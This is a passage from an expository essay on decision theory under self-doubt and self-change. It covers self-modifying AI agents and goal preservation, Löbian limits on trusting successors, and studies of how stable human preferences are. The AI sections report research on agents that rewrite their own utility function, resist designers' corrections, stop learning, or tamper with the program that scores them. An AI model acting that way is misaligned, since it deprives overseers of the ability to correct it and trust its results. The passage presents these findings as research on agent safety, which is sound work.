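No pill turns people into one-boxers. A person who accepted CDT's advice would have to train a disposition or bind herself, and either might fail on the day. In Newcomb's problem, partial success is still worthwhile. Suppose she will take one box with probability *s*, and the predictor foresees what she will actually do 99 times in 100:

EU = *s* × $990,000 + (1 − *s*) × $11,000

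Each percentage point of reliability she gains is worth $9,790. The alcoholic's case is different, because resolving to sit in the bar without drinking may be worse than staying at home if the resolution fails half the time. Before adopting a new rule, a person needs some idea of how often she will lapse and how much harm a lapse will do.

To follow a decision theory correctly, a person needs to know her own credences, values and options. In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein point out that people are unreliable judges of all three. Nobody can tell a credence of 0.523924357 from one of 0.523924358. A man may think he can pick up a $100 bill, then find that his back gives out when he bends down, so picking it up was never one of his options. Even a person who knew the correct decision theory could therefore follow it only imperfectly.

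Uncertainty about one's own credences can make expected utility theory recommend a rival theory. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine Jane, whose credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and who thinks each is equally likely. Two bets cost 25 cents each. The first pays $1 if it rains and her credence is 0.4, and the second pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is 0.6.

If her credence is 0.6, she values the first bet at 0.5 × 0.6 × $1 = 30 cents and buys it. It can't win, because her credence isn't the low one. If her credence is 0.4, she values the second bet at 30 cents and buys that, and it can't win either. In both cases she turns down the other bet, which she values at 20 cents. She therefore loses 25 cents regardless of her credence or the weather.

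Isaacs and Levinstein propose a "self-confident" theory, which considers only possibilities in which the agent has her actual credences, values and options. It would recommend that Jane avoid the bet that can't win and take the other, which is worth 40 cents by her actual credence. They use Good's theorem to argue that an expected utility maximiser like Jane should expect to do better by following the self-confident theory. Pettigrew's proof doesn't conflict with this, because he assumes that people apply their theories without error and without uncertainty about themselves.

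But Jane can't take the advice, because she would have to use a fact about herself that she doesn't know. An engineer could build the rule into a robot, whose choices can depend on its stored credences even if it has no accurate beliefs about them. A person who somehow acted this way would bet her life to win a nickel that her credences are exactly what they are, with no idea why she was doing it.

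The investor with a broker can write down what she would want the broker to do with the next ten gambles of a certain kind, and compare that with what she did when the last few came up. If the two don't match, her procedure contains a conflict. She then has to decide whether the instructions or the choices were the mistake, and she can do that before the next gamble arrives. This is more practical than advising her to adopt a slightly lower exponent for her caution, which is useless to her because she can't tell by introspection whether her exponent is 1.8 or 2.

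## Whether a self-modifying agent keeps its goals and its rule

The investor who compares her instructions with her choices may change her rule, but her goals stay the same. Self-modification means deliberately changing one's own beliefs, values or decision rule, so an agent capable of it could change its goals too. Suppose someone offers Ruth a pill that would make her content to be late. If she judges the pill by what she wants now, she should refuse it, because after taking it she would dawdle and miss meetings she now wants to attend.

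Researchers have mostly studied this reasoning in artificial agents. Omohundro argued in 2008, without mathematics, that any sufficiently intelligent system has a drive to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions also pursue it. Schmidhuber reached a similar conclusion about the Gödel machine, a program he designed. It may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite would raise its expected utility. The proof uses the program's current utility function, so the program can replace that function only if the change would raise expected utility as the current function measures it.

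Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument into a short proof. At each step, his agent chooses an action and the policy it will use next, where a policy is a rule for what to do after any sequence of events. The agent values each pair by its present utility function and changes policy only for a strict improvement. A better policy would have to choose a better pair than the present policy at some point. But the present policy already chooses the best pair at every point, so the agent never switches.

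The proof requires a constant discount rate, so it doesn't apply to Ainslie's hyperbolic discounters. It also requires that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program. Newcomb's predictor violates this condition, so the proof is compatible with the claim that an agent following CDT should, by CDT's standards, replace it.

### Three ways to judge a rewrite

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed that whether an agent keeps its goals depends on how it evaluates the future. In their model, every action does something in the world and can also install any new policy or utility function for the next step. They score the agent's performance by its original utility function, which they assume captures what its designers wanted.

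One of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that changes its utility function to give the maximum score of 1 whatever happens. Suppose it will play two games, each worth 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. It wins 60 per cent of the time when it tries and never when it doesn't care. It can add the command to its last move in the first game, so the change would affect its play only in the second. The table compares three kinds of agent, ignoring discounting.

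| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | Keeps its goal |

A hedonistic agent judges each outcome by the utility function it will have by then, so it gives even the first game full marks. An ignorant agent uses its present function but assumes it will keep playing the same way whatever it rewrites, so it sees no difference between the options and may ruin itself by accident. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but foresees that it would stop trying to win after the rewrite.

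Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function, in every situation the agent reaches. Hibbard needed a rule that the agent keeps its present policy in a tie, but this theorem holds however the agent breaks ties. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

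The theorem assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and knows what each rewrite would do. It also assumes that the agent cares about a rewrite only for its effects on the world, and that the world responds to what the agent does, not to how it is programmed.

Keeping a goal is desirable only if the goal is a good one. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. If they built it to learn its values gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a related danger, in which an agent improves its present performance with changes that make it less able to learn from later correction. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess player tampering with the program that reports who won, since it could do that without changing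 its goal.

### How small errors can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied what happens if the agent is only nearly perfect. Suppose the agent can earn up to 1 at each step, multiplies the value of rewards by 0.9 for every step of delay, and settles for any plan within 0.1 of the best. The most it can expect from an endless future is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

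One such plan is to work perfectly for 44 steps and then rewrite itself to do nothing for ever:

loss as judged at step 1 = 0.9⁴⁴ × 10 = 0.097

loss as judged at step 45 = 10

At the start, the plan falls within the agent's margin of error. By step 45, it has cost the agent everything it could still have earned. If ε is the initial margin and γ is the discount factor, Tětek and colleagues show that the expected loss, judged at step *t*, can be as large as:

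ε ÷ γ^(*t* − 1), up to a maximum of 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 23 | 1.0 |
| 45 | 10 |

The loss grows exponentially, and faster in agents that discount more steeply. With a discount factor of 0.5 and an initial margin of 1 per cent of the maximum, the agent could lose everything by the eighth step. By contrast, if an agent can't rewrite itself and its fixed policy is at most 0.1 short in every situation, it will still be at most 0.1 short at step 45.

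Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If later rewards really are worth less, it has lost only 0.1. But if its designers added the discount to make planning easier and care just as much about step 45 as step 1, the loss is a disaster.

Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about what will happen next, or too steep a discount rate. Their losses can be substantial. With a discount factor of 0.9, a utility function wrong by up to 0.01 at each step can lead to a loss of 0.2 out of 10, and probabilities off by up to 0.01 can lead to a loss of about 1.65. But these losses don't grow with time, because the agent never adopts a policy that is worse by its own mistaken standard, so its later policies are no more mistaken than the original.

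An agent that combines faulty knowledge with imperfect choice can still deteriorate exponentially, though Tětek and colleagues present this as a worst case. Their model leaves out anyone who might notice the decline and correct it. They leave open whether an agent that could reason accurately about its own fallibility would be more reluctant to rewrite itself.

### Why an agent may be unable to trust its own copy

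The realistic agent knows what each new policy would do. In practice, an agent might want a successor because the successor can work out things the agent can't, so the agent has to trust the successor's reasoning without predicting its choices. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that agents that require proof before trusting a successor run into a problem they called the Löbian obstacle.

*Working through a small tiling result*, an online post from 2025, describes a program that is asked either whether it wants some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. Its designer wants it and every later successor to take the chocolate. A program counts as good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The designer therefore has the program say yes to chocolate, and accept a successor only if it can prove that the successor is good.

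This program can't accept an exact copy of itself, because it would first have to prove that any program it can prove good really is good. By Löb's theorem, published in 1955, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" can also prove X. Let X be the false statement that a certain chocolate-refusing program is good. If our program could prove that its proofs of goodness are always right, this would cover X, and it could then prove X. A program that reasons correctly can't prove a false statement, so it can't prove that its proofs are always right and has to reject its copy.

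*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a program considering a rewrite can't certify even the reasoning it already uses, so the problem is more basic than mistrust of a successor.

The post solves this by weakening the definition of "good". A program now counts as good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts comes with a proof, at that time, that the successor is good in this same sense. The program can prove that its own copy is good, because the copy accepts successors only with such a proof. But it still rejects some harmless programs, such as one that accepts a successor after proving only that a proof exists. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had also found ways to build an endless series of agents in which each can justify the next and their powers of proof never fall below a set level.

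Limits on computing power don't remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem applies to proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces one of that version's assumptions with a proved bound. In that paper's setting the theorem is helpful, because it lets two copies of a program cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the required length of these proofs as an open problem.

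### Trust without proof

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that recent successes in AI have come from statistical learning, not logic, and that proofs about the world rest on assumed probabilities. An agent that works with probabilities can trust a successor without proving that it never makes mistakes.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, used this approach to sketch results for updateless decision theory. They say an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. For an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, they assume only that its success depends on how it behaves and not on how it is built. For any policy that involves rewriting itself, another policy then produces the same behavior without the rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

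Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since an agent that has decided everything in advance has no later decisions to trust. An agent that makes each choice separately is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one of their examples, you press a red or a green button, lose your memory of doing so, and choose again. You get $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing otherwise. If *q* is your probability that you press green the other time:

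EU(green) = 10*q*

EU(red) = 5(1 − *q*)

Red is better whenever *q* is below 1/3. An agent that expects itself to press red will therefore press red, and might want to modify itself to avoid this trap. Demski and colleagues show that such an agent trusts itself if it faces no such traps, but they admit that the result depends too heavily on this assumption. They also propose a narrower assumption, that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a later choice to its later self as by fixing the choice now, but this is close to assuming the trust they want to explain.

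In the 2025 paper, only some actions modify the agent, and their effects are certain. *Understanding Trust project update* describes a follow-up in which every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. This is closer to a person's situation, since any drink or late night might impair their later decisions.

An agent could also test its successors instead of reasoning about them, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test can be right about every possible program. Suppose a checker always reaches a verdict on whether a new version is an improvement. Someone can write a version that runs the checker on its own code, then performs badly if the checker approves it and well if the checker rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Letting the checker use randomness doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the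 time.

The guarantees hold again if the checker limits how long it tests each version and how many versions it considers, but they cover only the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower true performance. As with the agent that stops working after 44 steps, each change meets the agent's standard, but the damage accumulates in ways the standard doesn't measure. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as an open question how far such requirements will hold over long series of updates in systems built on language models.

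### Governing one's own mind

Agents in these models mostly have a complete utility function from the start. Doyle (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, described an agent that can revise any of its beliefs, desires and intentions as it reasons. The agent treats a revision like any other action, considering the consequences of holding a different belief or desire and choosing the revision with the highest expected utility. Doyle called this rational self-government. It covers both steering one's own reasoning directly and choosing "laws of thought" that then operate automatically. Ruth would be doing the second if she trained herself always to check her diary before estimating the traffic.

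Doyle thought people already do some of this when they settle controversies by adopting the explanation they like best, or read about a film partly to learn whether the people they identify with like it, and so whether they should too. Someone who learns to like her friends' favourite films because she fears being left out has changed one preference to satisfy another. This is consistent with the goal-preservation argument, because she judges the change by what she already wants.

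The agent also has to decide how much else to change when it revises something. Doyle discusses conservative revision, which makes the intended change and keeps as much of the previous state of mind as possible. The simplest measure counts how many attitudes the agent adds or drops. Suppose Ruth believes that her train is always on time, and that her watch and the station clock are both right. One morning the train arrives ten minutes late by both the watch and the clock. She can give up her one belief about the train or her two beliefs about the timepieces, so by this measure she should give up the one about the train. But counting gives a well-established truth no more weight than a rumour. Doyle therefore wants revisions to reflect how much each belief is worth, which raises the question of whose preferences should determine that worth.

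Doyle's agent may also have gaps in its preferences. If it has never compared punctuality with comfort, many utility functions fit the preferences it has, and they may recommend different actions. By his strict definition, the agent may then have no rational action until it adopts some temporary preferences. Part of self-modification for such an agent is deciding what its goals are, and it can't do that just by consulting the goals it already has.

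### How much of this applies to people

People have gaps like these too. They can't inspect their own rule as a program can read its code, and they often don't know what a change will do to them. A patient who starts a dopamine drug without being told that it can cause compulsive gambling is like the ignorant agent, who expects to go on choosing as before. Once warned, the patient can weigh the risk, as a realistic agent would.

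People also choose imperfectly, and in Tětek and colleagues' model this flaw lets losses grow. Someone who puts a little less effort into their work each year, and always finds the difference too small to matter, might eventually have a working life they would have rejected at the start. But the model's agent can turn itself into anything in a single step. People change more slowly, and friends or employers may object, so the exponential formula poorly predicts how fast a person will decline.

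The theorem about realistic agents also assumes that the agent cares about its goals only because of what they lead it to do. This assumption often fails for people, many of whom also care what sort of person they are. A child in the Turkish patience course may have wanted to become patient because she admired patient people. A man who resents a friend's success may want to stop resenting it, even if the resentment has never affected how he treats the friend. Their present values give both of them a reason to change what they want, apart from any effect on how they behave.

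All of these results concern changes that an agent chooses. Doyle distinguishes these from changes that happen to an agent through outside or bodily influences, and many of the changes people undergo are of the second kind. Fullhart's Russian nobleman doesn't decide at 20 to be right-wing at 60, so theorems about deliberate rewriting don't show that he will keep his politics. The goal-preservation argument still gives him a reason to act while he holds his present views, which he does by signing away the $50,000.

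## How stable people's choices are, and by whose standards a change is judged

Unlike Fullhart's nobleman, who knows at 20 what his politics will be at 60, most people can only guess how they will change. Psychologists and economists measure how much people's choices change by giving the same people similar tests months or years apart.

### From 19 to 30

Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, compared how well 146 people made decisions at 19 and at 30. The participants came from a long-running study of drug abuse that had deliberately recruited many children whose fathers had abused drugs. At both ages they took six written tests of whether they followed accepted principles for making decisions.

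The correlation between overall scores at 19 and at 30 was 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that two-thirds of the people in the better half at 19 were still there at 30, compared with the half expected by chance. Intelligence explains some of this stability, but the correlation was still 0.33 after Parker and colleagues controlled for two measures of cognitive ability.

| Test | Correlation between ages 19 and 30 |
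|---|---|
| Applying a stated rule, such as picking the player with the best average rating | 0.55 |
| Judging how many people of one's age approve of various kinds of misbehaviour | 0.29 |
| Ignoring money already spent that can't be recovered | 0.18 |
| Choosing the same way when the same options are worded differently | 0.17 |
| Giving probabilities that are consistent with one another | 0.07 |
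| Knowing how much one knows | −0.03 |

The last two figures are indistinguishable from zero. Without the rule-applying test, the overall correlation falls to 0.35. That test is also the least like an everyday decision, because the question gives the rule and the person only has to follow it.

These results don't show that people's resistance to being swayed by wording or sunk costs is unstable. At 19, the participants answered only two questions about sunk costs, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated, so the test was too unreliable to detect stability even if it existed.

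### What a correlation can't show

Suppose three people score 40, 50 and 60 at age 19, and 60, 70 and 80 at age 30. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, because the people's order and the gaps between their scores haven't changed, even though each person improved by 20 points. Parker and colleagues couldn't tell whether their participants had improved, because the adult tests used different questions from the youth tests.

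*Decision-making ability, psychopathology, and brain connectivity* describes a general measure of good decision-making that was fairly stable over time in adolescents and young adults and also rose with age. In *Decision-making Competence in Older Adults*, del Missier, Hansson and colleagues (2020) followed people aged 60 to 85 for five years and found that they became slightly more susceptible to wording but no worse at applying rules.

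Noise causes the opposite error, making steady people look changeable. A test's reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't random error. If the test is equally reliable on both occasions:

observed correlation = reliability × correlation of people's true scores

So if a test has a reliability of 0.25 and nobody changes at all, the observed correlation will still be only 0.25.

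*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. It estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for questions about how willing people are to take risks and 0.60 for questions about how often they do risky things, but only 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between lotteries, which economists have tended to favour. If someone's choices between lotteries differ from last year's, that is therefore weak evidence that their attitude to risk has changed.

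The measures also correlate weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average and about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds. The measures' unreliability explained very little of the variation in how well they agreed. A person may consistently call herself cautious, smoke heavily and pick the safe lottery, so a claim that her attitude to risk has changed means little unless we know which of the three it refers to.

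### Patience, age and bad luck

Measures of patience are somewhat more stable. In 2007 and 2008, Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, offered people at a free tax-advice centre in Boston 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner, and paid a tenth of the participants for real. Average patience was the same in both years. Among the 203 people who took part twice and answered consistently, the correlation between their patience in the first year and the second was about 0.5. Meier and Sprenger also estimated how much randomness there was in people's choices, and 0.5 was high compared with the correlation they would expect from that much randomness if preferences were fixed.

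Another way to separate noise from change is to compare retests after a short gap with retests after a long one. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* cites earlier work in which the correlation between people's patience scores was 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year. If hardly anyone's patience really changes in five weeks, then 0.77 is roughly the reliability of the test, and the correlation between people's true patience a year apart is 0.71 ÷ 0.77, or about 0.92.

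Bagaïni and colleagues found that people's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks are more stable in middle age than in youth or old age. Choices in lottery tasks showed no such pattern, perhaps because the data were too noisy to reveal one.

The evidence is mixed on whether events such as a lost job or a ruined harvest change how people choose. Using tax records, Meier and Sprenger found that changes in income, employment and family didn't predict whose patience would change. Chuang and Schechter (2015) review studies with conflicting results in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*. Rural Thais became more cautious after droughts and floods, and people in Mali became more patient when their income or savings rose. In rural Malawi, however, a death in the family or a shortfall in income made no difference to patience.

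Chuang and Schechter also followed households in rural Paraguay between 2002 and 2010. Theft, illness and loss of income had no consistent effect on the choices people made in experiments. But their choices about risk in one year hardly correlated with their choices in another, so it isn't clear that the experiments were measuring a preference. The participants had a median of five years' schooling, and many may have found the tasks confusing. Their answers to simple survey questions about how they treat other people were much more stable.

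A real change in choices may not reflect a change in values. Chuang and Schechter describe a study in which low-income Americans were more impatient about money just before payday, but no more impatient about non-monetary rewards. The most likely explanation is that they were short of cash.

### Expecting to stay the same

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people either how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years or how much they expected them to change in the next ten. Most participants were visitors to a French television programme's website. The researchers compared what 30-year-olds predicted with what 40-year-olds remembered, for example, since both answers cover the years from 30 to 40. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported.

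The older people might have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check, Quoidbach and colleagues used an American survey that had measured the same people's personalities about ten years apart. On an index where 1 means no change, the Americans scored 0.52. The French participants scored 0.51 for the change they remembered and 0.65 for the change they predicted. This suggests that people predicted too little change, although the two groups came from different countries and answered different questionnaires. Random error also lowers the score of anyone tested twice, so the Americans probably changed less than 0.52 implies.

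In a smaller experiment, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Another group would pay an average of only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier play that week. Quoidbach and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people overpay for future pleasures because they expect their tastes to last. Some participants may also have allowed for ten years of rising ticket prices.

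A subtler objection is that if Ruth is sure she will change but thinks she is equally likely to become more outgoing or less, her best single guess about her future score is still her present one. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered it by asking another group how much they would change "as a person", and got the same result.

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, improved on this design by following the same people over time. They tested 155 American students a year apart and 203 others in the four months around their graduation. On average, people underestimated their future change by 0.72 standard deviations, and later underestimated their past change by 0.51.

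Noise may also account for part of this. A person's predicted change is the difference between two answers given at one sitting, while the actual change is the difference between answers given months apart, which would vary somewhat even if the person stayed the same. A ten-question personality test was the only measure that didn't show the usual pattern, and it was more reliable than the five-question version that did.

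Molouki and colleagues also found that people expected to improve and mostly failed to foresee getting worse. This is harder to attribute to random error than their other finding, because random errors in both directions should cancel out. In the first group, students whose personality ratings fell over the year dropped by an average of 12 points out of 100, but had predicted a rise of nearly 4.

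### When the chooser can't know what it will be like

A person who will change more than she expects is planning for someone whose values partly differ from her own. She and her later self may disagree about whether the change was an improvement, and some decisions cause such changes.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people can't make some of these decisions rationally in the way they usually try to. When Ruth considers having a child, she is likely to imagine being a parent and compare that with life without children. But nobody can know what it is like to have a child until they have one, just as nobody can learn how durian fruit tastes from a description. Paul argues that Ruth therefore can't give parenthood a utility based on what it would be like, so she can't begin the expected-utility calculation.

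Unlike trying durian, becoming a parent may also change what she cares about most. If it does, even a perfect preview wouldn't settle whether she should judge parenthood by her present preferences or by those she would have as a parent. Paul compares this to an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all say that they love it, that you would too, and that no human could understand why.

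One reply is that Ruth doesn't need to know what an experience is like to estimate how good it will be. Someone who has enjoyed every grape she has ever eaten has reason to expect that she would enjoy a new variety. Similarly, Ruth can ask parents who resemble her. Suppose this leaves her 70 per cent confident that having a child would be worth 10 to her and 30 per cent confident that it would be worth −5:

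EU(child) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5

She can compare this with the value of her present life without imagining anything. Uncertainty about one's own future utilities enters the sum just as uncertainty about traffic does.

Paul accepts that people could choose this way, but thinks they would lose something. Ruth would be using statistics about other people to settle one of the most personal decisions of her life, perhaps against her own sense of what matters to her. That loss seems reasonable to accept, since she already relies on other people's experience when she chooses a career or a surgeon. Relying on testimony is a bigger problem in the vampire case. If becoming a vampire makes anyone love being one, vampires' enthusiasm is good evidence of how Ruth would feel afterwards, but poor evidence that she would be better off.

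Another reply appeals to higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what sort of experiences or desires to have. Ruth may want to try durian because it is new to her, whatever it tastes like. She may want to be someone who loves a child. Paul's own solution is similar. She suggests people can choose a transformative experience to discover who they would become, or decline it because they would rather not find out.

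A person can choose a life-changing experience in order to discover who they will become, but this reason gives little guidance about which experience to choose, because parenthood, war and heroin would all reveal a new self. Higher-order preferences, such as wanting to make that discovery, can change as well. Someone who has a child partly out of curiosity may later think that was a frivolous reason.

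### Giving every self a say

Richard Pettigrew, who tests decision theories by whether they recommend themselves, made a different proposal in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group with different preferences. The person evaluates an option by averaging the utilities her selves would give it, weighted by how much each self counts.

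Suppose Ruth's firm offers her a management job abroad. She used to despise managers, and she still values her free evenings more than status. She expects that if she took the job, this preference would change and she would come to love the work.

| | Takes the job | Stays |
|---|---|---|
| Past self | 2 | 6 |
| Present self | 4 | 6 |
| Future self, as that option would make her | 9 | 6 |

With weights of 0.2 for the past, 0.5 for the present and 0.3 for the future:

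value of the job = 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.1

value of staying = 6

So she stays. But if she weights the past at 0.1, the present at 0.3 and the future at 0.6, the job is worth 0.2 + 1.2 + 5.4 = 6.8, and she should take it. Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires one set of weights, so two people in Ruth's position could reasonably choose differently.

Pettigrew gives past selves some say, even though they won't be around to enjoy the result, because the present self often benefits from sacrifices they made. If Ruth spent her twenties training as a violinist, she may owe her younger self some consideration before she sells the violin.

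The sums also require a common scale. A 9 from the future manager has to mean more than twice as much as a 4 from Ruth today, and it isn't obvious what would make that true. Economists have the same problem when they compare one person's happiness with another's. Ruth can remember being her past selves, which gives her some basis for comparison, but she can't remember being the manager.

A future self may also be enthusiastic for bad reasons. If the firm used hypnosis to make its managers love their work, the 9 in the table would be the same. Ruth could give that self a low weight, but she would have to base the weight on a judgement about how that self came to have its values, which averaging can't supply.

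### Wanting to want something

Most of Paul's examples involve a single life-changing decision. Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people more often acquire new values gradually, through effort. She discusses a student who finds symphonies dull and struggles to stay awake through them, but takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music.

The student's reasons are puzzling. If she already valued the music for its own sake, she wouldn't need the class. If she only wanted a good grade or cultured friends, she wouldn't be trying to love music, and could stop listening once she got what she wanted. Callard says she acts on a *proleptic* reason, one that anticipates a value she can only partly grasp. She knows her present reason is inadequate and expects to understand later why the effort was worthwhile.

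On this account, the student tries to live up to the new value before she has it, and that value is the standard for how well she is doing. She therefore neither judges the change by her old standards nor makes a blind leap. If she finds herself skipping to the famous tunes, she can already see that as a failing.

This account describes many changes better than Paul's argument does. A couple who look after their friends' children, read about parenthood and talk for years about having a family aren't in the vampire's position. The account also differs from how the realistic agent reasons in the work on self-modification, where the agent accepts a new goal only if its present goal favours the change. The music student has some present desire to change, but that desire would be a poor measure of what she hopes to gain.

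Callard's account is less useful for choosing among possible changes. A recruit to a cult may also feel that he only dimly grasps its truth, work hard to see it, and treat his doubts as failings, so his experience resembles the music student's. Any difference between them lies in whether the value is real or in how the teachers bring about the change, and the recruit can't yet judge the value.

### Trusting a later opinion

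Philosophers have a more precise version of this problem for beliefs. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, under which a person should treat her own future credences as an expert's. If *h* is any claim:

P(*h*, given that my later credence in *h* will be *p*) = *p*

It follows that her credence now should equal the average of the credences she expects to have later. Suppose Ruth is about to check a weather forecast, and thinks it equally likely to leave her 90 or 30 per cent confident of rain. Her credence in rain now should be:

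0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

If it were 0.4, she would expect the forecast to raise her confidence on average, so she might as well raise it before she looks.

David Christensen gave a counterexample to the reflection principle in 1991. Suppose you have just swallowed a drug that you know makes people almost certain, within an hour, that they can fly. You therefore expect to become almost certain that you can fly. The principle implies that you should already be almost certain that you will be able to fly in an hour. But the drug's effect on your beliefs is no evidence that you will be able to fly, so you should instead take precautions, such as keeping away from windows.

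Van Fraassen had argued that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone who violates the principle by trading with her before and after the change. Christensen answered that the same is true of a married couple who disagree. Suppose the wife thinks the chance of rain is 0.4 and the husband thinks it is 0.6. A bookmaker can give the wife 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, then sell the husband the same bet for 60 cents. The couple lose 20 cents whether or not it rains, but nobody concludes that spouses must have the same opinions. Likewise, a person needn't agree now with a later self whose opinions she has reason to distrust.

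Forgetting is an exception, as drugs are. Ruth is certain today that she had soup for lunch, and she shouldn't start doubting it now just because she expects to be only 10 per cent confident of it in a year.

Wolfgang Spohn's paper *Strategic Rationality* describes how the philosopher Richard Jeffrey repaired the principle by limiting it to changes of opinion that the person now considers rational. Van Fraassen defended the original, arguing in part that opinions produced by such a drug may not count as the person's own, because her mental life has in a sense been interrupted. Spohn finds this too narrow a view of what it takes to remain the same person. Jeffrey's version seems closer to how people think, since someone who dreads what she will believe when drunk still expects to be the same person then.

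### Superior and inferior selves

Spohn extends this idea from beliefs to whole decisions. He points out that people plan for changes in themselves as well as in the world, for example by putting on glasses, writing things down before they forget, or refusing a first cigarette after quitting. He argues that to plan well, a person must judge whether each possible future self's point of view would be better than her present one, worse, or merely different.

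His main example is a dinner in the countryside with good wine. The diner can go by car or taxi, and if he drives, he will have to decide late at night how to get home.

| Plan | Value judged sober | Value judged after the wine |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi both ways | −40 | −40 |
| Car there, taxi home | −30 | −30 |
| Car both ways | −50 | −5 |

The second plan is the best by his sober judgement. But he knows that if he has the car, he will drive it home, because by then the risks will seem trivial. His real choice is therefore between the taxi at −40 and the car at −50, so he orders the taxi. This follows Strotz's advice to choose among the plans one will actually follow. Spohn also asks whose figures he should use. If he trusted his later self, as he would trust a later self who had read a map or a weather report, he would take the car and look forward to a cheap journey home.

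The same method applies to changes of values, but the resulting advice depends on how the person regards her later self. In the example of Ruth's job abroad, suppose that as a manager she would rate her old life at only 3.

| How Ruth now regards the manager she would become | Value of the job | Value of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As having worse judgement | 4, by her present values | 6 | Stays |
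| As having better judgement | 9 | 3, by the manager's values | Takes the job |
| As merely different | 9, by the manager's values | 6, by her present values | Takes the job |

In the last case, Ruth judges each life by the standards she would have while living it. Spohn thinks this suits changes that come with age. This approach has the same problem as Pettigrew's average, because 9 and 6 come from different selves and may not be on the same scale. But unlike Pettigrew, Spohn has the person judge her future selves before doing any arithmetic, so she can disregard the hypnotised manager's verdict.

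Spohn takes the judgement that one self is superior to another as given, but he observes some regularities in how people make it. They generally trust changes that come from learning more and distrust those that come from forgetting. They also look more kindly on changes of taste that they began themselves than on those that others forced on them, which he thinks is why advertisers try to work unnoticed. He admits that many cases are unclear, such as that of a workaholic, who may think his dependence on work is the best thing in his life or that it is ruining his life.

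### Asking how the change comes about

Jeffrey's restriction and Spohn's question both suggest that a person considering a course, a tool or a drug should ask whether she now has reason to trust the process that would produce her later opinions or values. Expecting to be satisfied afterwards doesn't settle this, since the people who become vampires in the thought experiment are satisfied too.

Training often changes people's choices in ways they can endorse by the standards they already hold. Before playing the game about the missing neighbour, a student can read the lesson on testing one ingredient at a time and see why it is sound. If she expects the lesson to change her mind, she has reason to prefer her later view. She should be more careful with a course that also tries to change what she wants. The Turkish patience course gave children something to consider and left them room to disagree.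 A course that praised savers and shamed spenders might have made them just as patient, but there would have been less reason to trust the change.

A good record can give people reason to trust a tool they don't understand. A Go player who can't follow a program's reasoning, for example, can still believe its evaluations because it wins. Moral advice has no comparable record. If a participant in the ChatGPT experiment had known that chance would decide which moral argument she read, she would have had no reason to defer to the opinion she was about to form, because the same process could as easily have led her to the opposite one.

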